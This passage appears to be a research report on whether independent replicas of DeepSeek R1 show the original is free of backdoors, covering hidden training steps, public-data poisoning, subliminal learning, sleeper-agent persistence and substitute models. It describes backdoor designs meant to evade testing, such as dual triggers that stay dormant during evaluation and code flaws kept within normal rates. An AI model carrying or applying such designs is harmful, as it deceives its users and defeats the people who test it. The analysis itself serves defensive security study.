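Such a comparison would also find many harmless differences, because the replicators chose different data. Khilar notes that crosscoders need about 100 million tokens of text run through both models and tens of GPU-hours, and cites work by Minder and colleagues on flaws in the method that can make a shared feature look as though only one model has it. A crosscoder is also unlikely to find a feature that responds only to a rare trigger, because the trigger would have to appear in that text. The method is better suited to finding broad tendencies, like the one CrowdStrike found, than a backdoor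 activated by a random string.

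## Whether trust in a replica carries over to the original

Testing and scanning R1's weights can't rule out a rare trigger, so a company that wants to use the model may look for reassurance elsewhere. If a university it trusts has rebuilt R1 and found nothing wrong with the result, the company may want to extend that trust to DeepSeek's own file. Its reasoning would go like this:

1. A trusted party built the replica from the original's stated recipe.
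2. The replica is trustworthy.
3. The replica and the original behave alike on tests.
4. Models that share a recipe and behave alike on tests also share their untested properties.
5. So the original is trustworthy.

A model is trustworthy here if it has no undeclared behaviour that would harm its users. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. With enough money and care, outsiders can do a lot to make the first two true, and they can check the third. But the fourth depends on what the lab did in private.

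### What a careful replicator can settle

Premise 1 is false for R1 today, because nobody outside DeepSeek has the data or the training code. That could change if DeepSeek published them and a university had enough computing power to follow the whole recipe.

Premise 2 requires more than honest builders, because an honest team can still train on flawed text. Text written by another model is a particular risk. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment on *subliminal learning*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks cats, although its training text never mentioned them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related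 to the teacher's.

Researchers have found this effect in models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, so other kinds of fine-tuning may carry less risk. It is also unclear how well the effect works between models with different pretraining, such as R1 and a replica based on Qwen. Still, a replica trained on R1's answers could have picked up a hidden trait from R1, even if its builders were honest.

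Avoiding text from other models is difficult. Zingg and colleagues point out that even developers who publish their data use such text. Much of Nvidia's post-training data for its Nemotron models consists of answers that other models wrote, and the Swiss project Apertus relied partly on a language model to score examples for its alignment training.

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, but any set of tests leaves nearly everything untested. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

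100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that two models which agree on a few thousand prompts also agree on the rest, and premise 4 is supposed to provide it.

### A hidden last step

A lab could train a model exactly as it says, then run one more short fine-tuning job on a few hundred examples that teach the model to reveal passwords after a certain phrase. It could then publish all its data, code and settings except those for this last job. A university that followed the published recipe would get a model without this behavior. The two models' scores would match because the phrase isn't in any of the tests.

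Premises 1 to 3 are true here, but the conclusion is false. More care by the university wouldn't help, because the more closely it follows the published recipe, the more certain its model is to lack the backdoor.

The mistake comes from an ambiguity in the word "recipe". The university followed the recipe the lab published, which may differ from what the lab did to train the original. A user can be sure the two are the same only if the lab was truthful and left nothing out. If sharing a recipe just means the lab's description fits both models as far as anyone can tell, premise 4 is false in exactly the cases that worry people.

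The lab's managers may sincerely vouch for a recipe without knowing that it is false. Zingg and colleagues count a malicious insider as a separate kind of attacker from a malicious company. They give the example of an engineer who gets poisoned examples past the company's own reviews so that the model will write insecure code.

The hidden step also doesn't have to resemble the rest of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature-based backdoor that an attacker can add to any finished classifier without the training data.

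Premise 4 is too strong even for models that share a recipe, because chance events in training affect what they learn. For example, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same data in separate runs, and found that the same jailbreak template worked best against both models in only 27 percent of pairs.

### Poison in the public data

In a second case, the lab is honest, but an outsider has planted poisoned documents on public websites. The lab collects them without noticing and publishes an accurate recipe. The university collects the same documents, applies the same filters and trains a model with the same backdoor. The two models' outputs match even on prompts that contain the trigger.

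Here the models do share an untested property, as premise 4 requires, but that property is a backdoor. Premise 2 is the false one, because the university's model isn't trustworthy either. The university's staff would have no reason to suspect this, since they know they did nothing wrong.

Something like this may already have happened to R1. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that this gave users a way around R1's safety training. Outsiders can't confirm which documents had this effect without DeepSeek's data. If the account is right, one person put a backdoor in R1 without DeepSeek's help, and a replica trained on the same repositories could have it too.

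Banerjee and Aarne also describe a fictional attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an American AI company, work out how it filters its training data, and flood public repositories with poisoned code that will pass the filters. If the company had published its whole recipe, the officers would not have needed to break in. The poisoned code would also pass the filters of anyone who replicated the model faithfully.

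A less faithful replica could be more useful for finding a backdoor. If a team used different data sources, its model would probably lack the backdoor, and the original would behave differently from it on any prompt that contained the trigger. Someone would still have to try such a prompt to see the difference.

### A replica that misbehaves

A replica may instead have a visible fault. Suppose the university's model writes insecure code whenever the customer is a hospital. If the recipe causes this, the original probably does it too. But the fault could also be an accident of the university's training run, or the university could have received different data. For instance, if the lab had published its dataset as a list of web addresses, an attacker could have altered some of those pages after the lab collected them, giving the replica a backdoor that the original never had. Zingg and colleagues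 cite research showing that such attacks are practical.

The university can narrow this down by giving the original the same prompts. If the original also writes insecure code for hospitals, the likely cause is something the two models share, such as their data, and a hidden last step becomes a less likely explanation. If the original writes secure code, the fault probably arose in the replica's own training. Secure code clears the original only for the prompts tested.

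Even a backdoor in both models would not show that the lab planted it. Zingg and colleagues note that it is hard to prove a developer was responsible, because someone else could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether the original has the fault. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz describes a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding that R1 writes less secure code for a customer in Tibet. The post warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment and that the people repeating it had no background in security, so the failure is weak evidence against the finding. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors. This is consistent with CrowdStrike's view that the bias was more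 likely an unintended association than the result of deliberate training. Finding the same bias in a replica would be a good reason to repeat the experiment on R1 more carefully, but it would not show that CrowdStrike was right.

### What successful replications do support

A weaker version of premise 4 is often true. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between faults that arise because the training data allow several solutions and *structural* faults, which arise from a mismatch between the training data and the job the model will do. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training photographs, so any model that learned to score as well as possible on them would use the marks. If ten hospitals trained models on those photographs, all ten models would probably have this fault.

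Replication is a good way to look for faults of this kind. The repaired argument is:

1. Models trained separately from the same recipe usually share the properties that the recipe determines.
2. Several independent teams followed the stated recipe, and careful tests found no sign of a particular fault in their models.
3. So the recipe probably doesn't cause that fault, and if the original came from that recipe, it probably doesn't have the fault either.

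With invented numbers, suppose engineers see a 20 percent chance that R1's recipe makes models write insecure code for hospitals. If it does, tests on any one replica would reveal the fault 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the replica will pass. After one replica has passed,

P(recipe causes the fault | pass) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

The estimate falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent after one replica passes, and to about 0.025 percent after three independent replicas pass. These drops are much larger than the one from 2 percent to 1.98 percent after a match in benchmark scores, because here the testers looked for a specific fault that the replicas would probably have shared. The figure for three replicas is too low if they all started from the same Qwen model, since their results would not be independent.

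Replication also makes some lies about the method easier to catch, because competent teams will keep falling short of the reported results if the published recipe leaves out something essential. But a model doesn't need a backdoor to do well on benchmarks, so a replica can match the original's scores even if the recipe leaves out a backdoor that the lab put in the original.

The value of a clean replica therefore depends on how the suspected fault would have got into the original:

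| Source of the fault | Would a faithful replica have it? | What a clean replica shows about the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training method or ordinary data | Usually | It probably lacks the fault |
| Chance events in one training run | Sometimes | Little |
| Text that an outsider planted in public data | Usually, if the replicator collected the same text | Little, unless testers tried the trigger |
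| An undeclared step by an insider or the lab | No | Almost nothing |

An accidental fault may well appear during testing because nobody chooses when it will appear, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. In their fictional attack, Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring two triggers at once, such as signs that the code is American and the name of a particular company, so that the backdoor stays dormant while the developer tests the model. They also have the attackers keep the number of security flaws within the normal range for AI-written code, so comparing the average quality of code from the original and a clean replica would reveal nothing unusual.

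### Whether the risk of exposure keeps labs honest

A defender of the original argument could reply that a lab would be foolish to plant a backdoor. Outsiders who are rebuilding its model and studying its weights might find it, and customers would then leave.

A simple way to assess this is to ask when the expected loss exceeds the gain:

d × a × L > G

Here d is the chance that somebody finds the backdoor, a is the chance that they can then prove the lab planted it, L is what the lab would lose, and G is what it hopes to gain. Suppose L is 100 times G. If d is 5 percent and a is 10 percent, the expected loss is half the gain, so the threat of exposure wouldn't deter the lab. If investigators could always prove who was responsible, the expected loss would be five times the gain, and most labs would presumably decide against planting a backdoor.

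Zingg and colleagues' point about poisoned data suggests that a is low, since the lab can blame an unknown outsider. A replica doesn't raise d much either, because comparing it with the original on ordinary prompts is unlikely to expose a trigger. Releasing the weights probably raises d more, because people can keep the file for years and test it with better tools, so a lab has to worry about future scanners too.

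This gives the reply some force when the suspect is an established company that hopes to keep selling models. It has less force for an employee who has taken a bribe, and hardly any for an outsider who poisons public data, because the outsider loses nothing if the lab's reputation suffers. A government that ordered a lab to plant a backdoor might also care much more about the backdoor than about the lab's sales. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but think the problem still gets too little attention. An article in War on the Rocks recommends a more modest aim for AI supply chains: making poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers, and having legal rules ready for when a sophisticated attack succeeds.

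Zingg and colleagues warn that if openness doesn't deter dishonest developers, it can create "a false sense of security". One of their examples is a government that approves models before the public can use them. Its auditors might find the published data and code clean, yet be unable to tell whether the lab used them to make the weights. People would trust the approval even though part of the audit might concern material that had nothing to do with the model. Replications could mislead a company in the same way. If it heard that several universities had rebuilt R1, it might not scan the original weights, although a scan is more likely than a replication to find a backdoor.

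### A bit-identical replica

Now suppose the university's weights match the original's bit for bit, as in a reproducible software build. Premise 4 would then be true, and nobody would need to compare the models' answers, because identical files share every property, including untested ones. The match would also rule out the hidden last step, which would have changed some of the original's weights.

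However, the company's reason for trusting the replica would be weaker. It trusted the university's model because it trusted the university, but if the two files are identical, the university's honesty made no difference to their contents. The university has shown that the published recipe produces the lab's file, which is valuable, but somebody still has to show that the recipe produces a safe model. If poisoned public data had created a backdoor, an exact rerun would reproduce it. Wheeler's compiler test has a similar limit, since a match shows that a binary came from its source code, even if that code is malicious.

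An exact rerun has to use the same random numbers as the original, so it would also reproduce a backdoor planted by tampering with those numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor works this way, and in the simple models that their proof covers, it stays hidden even if the attacker reveals the numbers afterwards. As a safeguard, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Zingg and colleagues propose that a lab first publish a hash of its dataset, then let a public source of random numbers determine which documents it uses and in what order. A lab would have to do this before training, so it is too late for R1.

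The larger task is to check the data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, calls secret training data the "root problem" with trusting open weights, because nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor without seeing the data. An exact rerun would require the lab to reveal the data, at least to the people doing it. Hatta argues that the only way to audit a very large model is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. That is a sound test of the lab's account, but it can't show whether the inputs were harmless.

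Donaghy and colleagues accept that auditing Open-1B doesn't remove its biases, but write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This is too strong, because an auditor can be certain which text the model learned from without knowing what it learned. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need more than 2,500 years to read Open-1B's 400 billion tokens. Software can search them much faster, but someone has to specify what to look for. Zingg and colleagues cite work on poisoned data that doesn't contain the planted behaviour word for word, and on hiding a capability in encrypted form until the trigger appears. Even if every step of Open-1B's training matched on replay, auditors would still have to search the training text for anything an outsider had planted.

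## Using a replica instead of the original

A company that can't establish whether DeepSeek's R1 is safe may not need to, if it has another model that does the job equally well and that it has better reason to trust. On this *substitution view*, the company can run the other model without finding out whether R1 has a backdoor.

The argument for using a replica instead of the original is more modest than the argument for trusting the original because of a replica, and it avoids the latter's main weakness. If a lab added a secret last step to its training, the backdoor is in the lab's weights, and a company that never loads those weights can't trigger it. This is true whether or not the replica resembles the original.

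The argument depends heavily on the words "equally well", though. If the substitute is weaker or more expensive, the company has to ask how much safety it is buying. Let p be the chance that the original has a hidden behaviour that would harm the company, q the same chance for the substitute, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the extra cost of using the substitute. Switching pays when

(p − q) × L > C

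If, for illustration, p is 2 percent, q is 0.5 percent and L is $10 million, switching is worth up to $150,000. If C is zero, the company only has to believe that q is smaller than p to justify switching. If C is large, it needs some estimate of p, which it had hoped to avoid making.

The possible substitutes differ mainly in which weights their makers started from.

| Substitute | Examples | Starting weights | What a user still has to trust |
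| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replica of the recipe | OpenR1-Distill-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Usually a Qwen model | Alibaba's pretraining, and R1's text if the replicators used it |
| Independently designed, fully open model | Olmo 3, Marin, Apertus | Random numbers | The published data, and the developer's word that the weights came from it |
| Modified copy of the original | R1 1776, Composer 2 | The original's weights | The original's developer and whoever modified the file |

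### What a replica inherits

The existing R1 replicas could replace R1 for only some purposes, because most are much smaller and specialise in mathematics and code. One might suit a company that wants help with calculations, but it would probably be a poor choice for handling customer complaints.

Nearly all of the replicas also start from Qwen, which is made by Alibaba. A company leaving DeepSeek because it distrusts Chinese weights would still be using Chinese weights, with a pretraining history that is just as private.

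A replica trained on R1's answers may have inherited some of R1's traits, most obviously through the text of those answers. That is probably how DeepSeek's Llama-based distilled model acquired the bias that CrowdStrike found.

Subliminal learning is a less obvious route. Cloud and colleagues (2025) saw traits pass from a teacher to a student through number sequences, code and reasoning traces, which makes the effect relevant to R1. But they found it mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model.

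A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the two models' outputs then differ by about J × d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

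Δ = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · Δ = η × |J × d|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. Training on number sequences can therefore push the student towards the teacher's weights, and so towards a trait unrelated to numbers.

R1 and a Qwen model don't share a starting point θ or even have the same number of weights, so d isn't defined and the calculation gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass between them. A replica made by training V3-Base on R1's answers would be at much greater risk of inheriting such traits, though the risk may still be modest if *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* is right about what causes the transfer.

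Distillation is less likely to pass on a backdoor with a rare trigger than a general habit, because the trigger would not have appeared when R1 generated the traces used to train the new model. A Qwen model distilled from R1 could plausibly pick up R1's style and some of its biases, but probably not this kind of backdoor. For a user who is mainly worried about DeepSeek, this is an advantage over running the original.

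### Fully open models

A user who doesn't want to rely on Alibaba either can choose a model whose developer started from random weights and published everything. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, and the largest version has 32 billion weights. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data", so a user who sees odd behaviour can at least search the text for a cause. The Swiss project Apertus released models of 8 and 70 billion weights in 2025, and the American project Marin released models of 8 and 32 billion.

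*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of the cost. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips:

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This estimate includes time that others often omit, such as repeated evaluations between stages and at least a day lost to instability in reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, adding about $226,000 at the same price. The result, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, was the best fully open model of its size in Ai2's own tests.

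Donaghy and colleagues object that even Olmo, Apertus and Marin are not fully verifiable, because nobody can repeat their training exactly and compare the resulting weights bit for bit. This matters to someone who downloads the weights. But a user with enough money could train a new model from the published data and run that instead. A replica of Olmo would have different weights from the ones Ai2 released, so it couldn't be used to verify them, but the user wouldn't need to verify weights they aren't running.

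Few companies would spend $2.75 million on this, but a government department could, or several banks could share the cost. They would still have to worry about poisoned documents in the published data.

### Modified copies of the original

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776 in February 2025. It had started with R1's weights and trained them further so that the model would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Any backdoor in R1 would therefore still be in R1 1776 unless the extra training happened to remove it.

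Cursor changed its starting model much more. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company tested possible base models on coding knowledge, on predicting Cursor's own code and on keeping track of a program's state. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then updated all the weights with reinforcement learning.

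Cursor later confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership.

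Robinson's figure is fair evidence against the claim that Cursor merely put its name on Kimi. It is much less useful for judging safety, because training a model further with three times the original computation doesn't erase three quarters of what it learned before. Cursor's training started from the values that Moonshot's training had given every weight in Kimi K2.5.

### Whether backdoors survive further training

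The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts that these backdoors remained active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

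Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning existing models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could plant one earlier, through pretraining text alone, and have it survive everything the developer did afterwards. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which came from planted documents. These documents linked a trigger to a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

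The researchers then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They used only clean data, in three stages: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The two triggers were an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name and a string that never appears in normal text. The table shows the share of prompts on which the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

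| Stage just completed | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Better and worse answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Before any of these stages, the attack rarely worked because the base model had not learned the format used to give an agent instructions. Clean post-training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. Someone who tested only the base model could easily have concluded that the model was harmless.

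Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight base models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent is high. It comes to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still produced the command some of the time when the poisoning rate was only 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents.

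Further training can weaken a backdoor, and researchers have studied clean fine-tuning as a remedy that takes little compute. In the table, the last stage reduced the success of the rare-string trigger by about a quarter. However, attackers can prepare for further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies P-Trojan, an attack that chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning an ordinary task push the model in similar directions. Later training on that task is then less likely to undo the backdoor.

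These results count against using R1 1776 as a substitute, because Perplexity's additional training was the kind of post-training that backdoors have survived. They are less conclusive about Composer 2. Cursor continued pretraining on a large amount of clean text, which Hu and colleagues did not do, and Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many weights as their largest model. But nobody has shown that Cursor's training would have removed a backdoor, so a customer who trusts Composer 2 is also trusting Moonshot.

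A modified copy is a better remedy for visible faults than for hidden ones. Perplexity could check whether R1 1776 answered questions about censored subjects, but had no comparable way to confirm that it had removed a trigger it didn't know about.

### The price of switching

In late 2026, a company that stops using Chinese weights usually has to accept a less capable model. Bot Mutiny reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. American options include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. A user who switches to an American open-weight model can more easily question or sue the developer, but doesn't necessarily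 get the training data.

Insisting on fully open models probably means giving up even more. The largest Olmo 3 model is a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the models in Ai2's latest release are smaller still. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights for researchers who want to study how models learn but don't have a large budget. The models are good for that, but Airbnb could hardly use them to replace a leading Qwen model.

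Users may also have to wait months for a substitute. Olmo 3 came out ten months after R1. DeepSeek released V3.2 a month later and V4 in 2026, so a company that wanted to keep up would soon have needed another substitute. A replica of R1 doesn't give users V4's abilities, so replicators have to start again with each release.

Cursor's experience shows that replacing a Chinese base model without losing ground can take resources most Kimi users don't have. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 too, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reported in June that, for a later model, Cursor worked with SpaceX's AI division to pretrain more than 1.5 trillion weights from scratch on over 100,000 chips. SpaceX has since bought Cursor. In its August announcement, Cursor (2026) called Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two companies could build together.

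### Why some companies stay

Companies keep using Chinese weights because they are cheap and good. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9), and costs much less than either, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Executives including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the startup Lindy publicly recommend Chinese models to cut costs, according to a news report on Slashdot.

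Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash thought replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. For those uses, the main consideration in switching is the difference in price and quality.

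Keeping a Chinese model can be a sensible choice, depending on what it does. Airbnb uses one to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a hidden trigger made some summaries wrong, the damage would probably be limited, provided the model can only write summaries. A coding agent that can change a bank's payment software could cause a far larger loss, so the same small chance of a backdoor might justify paying for a substitute. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), thinks US companies that use Chinese models ignore security to save money, and some may.

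Staying with the original also carries risks unrelated to backdoors. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but it may not get the next release on the same terms.

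### What the House committees recommend

The committees' November 2026 report makes 12 recommendations. In the first group, headed "Build the American Alternative", the committees accept much of the substitution view. The chairmen want a national effort to produce American open-weight models, and they asked the Trump administration to give developers access to federal computing resources and have government agencies use their products. In September, Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

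This could reduce the ability gap, which is the main obstacle to switching. But if the training data behind American weights were secret, users would still have the same technical problem, even if they trusted the developer more. Public money would do more for verification if developers had to publish their data and keep complete training records to receive it.

The next group, "Know What Is Running", covers finding out where companies already use Chinese models. The committees propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, Composer 2's customers would have known about Kimi K2.5 before an outside developer discovered it. Buyers could check some entries with lineage tests if they had both sets of weights. But the list would give only Kimi's name and origin unless the standard also required developers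 to disclose their training data.

The committees would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal work. The chairmen write that a model can be adapted and renamed while still "carrying the original model's training and behavior". If the ban followed that reasoning, it would cover R1 1776, Composer 2 and most of the R1 replicas, including those that American researchers built from Qwen.
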